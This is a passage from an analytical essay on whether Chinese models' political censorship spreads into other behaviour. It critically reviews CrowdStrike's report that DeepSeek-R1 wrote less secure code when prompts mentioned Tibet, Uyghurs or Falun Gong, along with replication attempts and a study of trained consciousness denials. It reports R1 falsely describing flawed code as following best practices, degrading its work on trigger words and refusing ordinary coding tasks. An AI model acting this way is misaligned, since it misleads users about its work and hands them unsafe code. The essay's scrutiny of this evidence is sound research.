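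The language of a question can also shift a model's political answers, even without Chinese censorship training. In *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers closer to Beijing's positions in Chinese than in English. A likely reason is that a larger share of their Chinese training text than of their English reflects the government's views. This could also cause some of the difference in the table, though it would not explain why Qwen's rate stayed the same.

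### Insecure code for Tibet

A more serious kind of leakage would be a loss of skill on ordinary work that merely mentions a censored subject. The American security company CrowdStrike reported such an effect in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025). Its researchers ran the full DeepSeek-R1 directly, without the filters that DeepSeek's app might add. They gave it 50 programming tasks and varied one line of the system prompt, which said whom the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or an organisation run by Uyghurs.

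The researchers sent each of the 50 tasks five times with each of the 121 versions of this line, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a person had also rated.

With no added description, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, even though the tasks were the same. This is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%. CrowdStrike also reports significantly less secure code after mentions of Falun Gong or Uyghurs. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after planning the whole program in its reasoning.

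In one case, R1 also made false claims about its work. Researchers asked it for code to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the program, and the code was invalid, but its response described the code as following PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community. R1 built a working site but left the administrator's page open to anyone. It made less severe mistakes when they asked for a football fan site.

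Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Lawfare), suspected that CrowdStrike had picked out its most striking results. The company gives an exact rate for one very specific description but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet, and Uren assumed the results for those were less bad.

A rough calculation shows why the missing rates matter. Each description accounts for 50 × 5 = 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, and if all the answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is

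√(0.19 × 0.81/250 + 0.272 × 0.728/250) ≈ 0.0375,

or about 3.75 percentage points. The reported rise is 2.2 times as large. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that big about 1.4% of the time, so among 120 descriptions with no real effect, one or two would be expected to show it. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence if it is simply the highest of the 120. It would be much stronger if most of the descriptions that mention Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong had raised the rate. CrowdStrike's summary suggests a pattern of this kind, but the full results would be needed to confirm it.

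CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code. It tentatively attributes the behavior to emergent misalignment. Political training may have taught the model to associate names such as "Falun Gong" with something bad, causing it to behave badly when they appear. The company says it lacks the information to test this.

Results from a smaller version of R1 count against this explanation. CrowdStrike tested this model, made by training Meta's Llama 70B on the full R1's answers, and found that its biases in code were often more extreme than the full model's. Yet Casademunt and colleagues found that it stated falsehoods on censored topics significantly less often than the full R1. If political training caused the insecure code, we would expect the less censored model to write less of it. Both models might instead have learnt from R1's answers to write worse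 code in these contexts, or the censorship and the insecure code may be largely unrelated.

### Attempts to repeat the result

The nearest thing to a replication is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?*, for which the American consulting firm tested four newer Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, using prompts in the same form as CrowdStrike's. Its technical appendix lists Tibet, Falun Gong and a Uyghur human rights group among the descriptions, but gives changes in security only for a US federal agency. That description raised the vulnerability score by 130% for Qwen3-Coder. It also raised the scores of DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5, one by 20% and the other by 5%, though it is unclear which rose more. Kimi K2.5's score did not change, and Claude's fell by 18%.

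These figures do not test whether political censorship spreads into code, because an American agency is not a censored subject. They are also imprecise, because Booz Allen scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 runs, largely because the models often refused. With five models and 27 descriptions, each combination had fewer than eight scored runs on average. The firm found no proof that the flaws were intentional but still recommends banning Chinese models from government work. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it sells technology to the US government and would like to help test foreign models.

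*SecDrift* (2026) tested whether naming an industry in the prompt affects the security of code and found no significant effect in either direction. This makes it less likely that the words "industrial control system" caused the rise in insecure code that CrowdStrike saw, leaving the mention of Tibet or chance as possible explanations. However, the experiment's prompts included no political descriptions, and DeepSeek R1 produced code for only 43% of them.

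No published test has therefore confirmed that politically sensitive names affect the security of code. CrowdStrike's result is a reason to check for this kind of leakage, but it is too incomplete to show that censorship causes it.

### Trained denial of consciousness

Companies outside China also train models to give set answers on certain subjects, including the model itself. DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, studied how 115 models talk about their preferences and experience. In each of 4,595 conversations, the model named the creative writing prompt it would choose for its own enjoyment, wrote a response to it, and then answered a survey about what the activity had been like.

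Models denied having preferences in 11.4% of the conversations and denied having experience in 18.0% of the surveys. The rates varied widely between developers. The Qwen 3.5 models made these denials 82 to 95% of the time at both stages, while Meta's Llama models almost never did. GPT-5.1 denied having preferences in 5% of conversations but denied having experience in 85%. Models that began with a denial later denied experience 52 to 63% of the time, compared with 10 to 16% for the rest.

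DeTure argues that a model trained to misrepresent its own states cannot be trusted to report accurately on anything else, but the study does not measure this. Both denials are about the model's inner life, so the link between them shows consistency only within one topic. The claim that dishonesty spreads to other topics rests on the emergent misalignment experiments, including those by Hu and colleagues. DeTure leaves the direct test to future work, which would compare each model's rate of denial with how faithfully its written reasoning reflects its answers.

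It is also unclear whether the denials are false, because nobody knows whether these models have experiences. DeTure says the study measures whether a model's statements are consistent with each other, not whether they are accurate. A model that names a favourite writing prompt when asked has followed an instruction, which is weak evidence of a preference. The denials may be a trained policy on one topic, as in the censored models, but they cannot be counted as untruthful when the truth is unknown.

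### Comparisons without a twin

To find out how censorship affects a model, researchers would need to compare it with an uncensored model of the same size, with the same pretraining text and the same later training except for the political part. Chinese and American models differ in all of these. DeepSeek V4 Pro's eight-month lag could be due to fewer chips, less money or different data, and censorship may not have contributed at all. Kimi K2 Thinking's high score doesn't rule out a small loss of capability either, since nobody knows what the model would have scored without its political training.

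The source of the falsehoods is uncertain for the same reason. Developers may have trained the models to give official answers, or the models may have absorbed them from Chinese text that censors had already filtered. Pan and Xu found that the language of a question mattered less than where the model came from, which suggests that filtered text does not fully explain the falsehoods. But Chinese companies may also choose different training text than other companies do, in every language.

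A developer could settle much of this by fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model on the same data, except that only one copy gets the political examples. Outsiders can run an easier test now, because R1 and R1 1776 are free to download. They could give both models CrowdStrike's prompts and publish the rates of insecure code for all 121 descriptions. If mentions of Tibet make R1's code less secure but not R1 1776's, political training is a plausible cause. If both models get worse by the same amount, the cause probably lies elsewhere, or in something that Perplexity's training did not remove.
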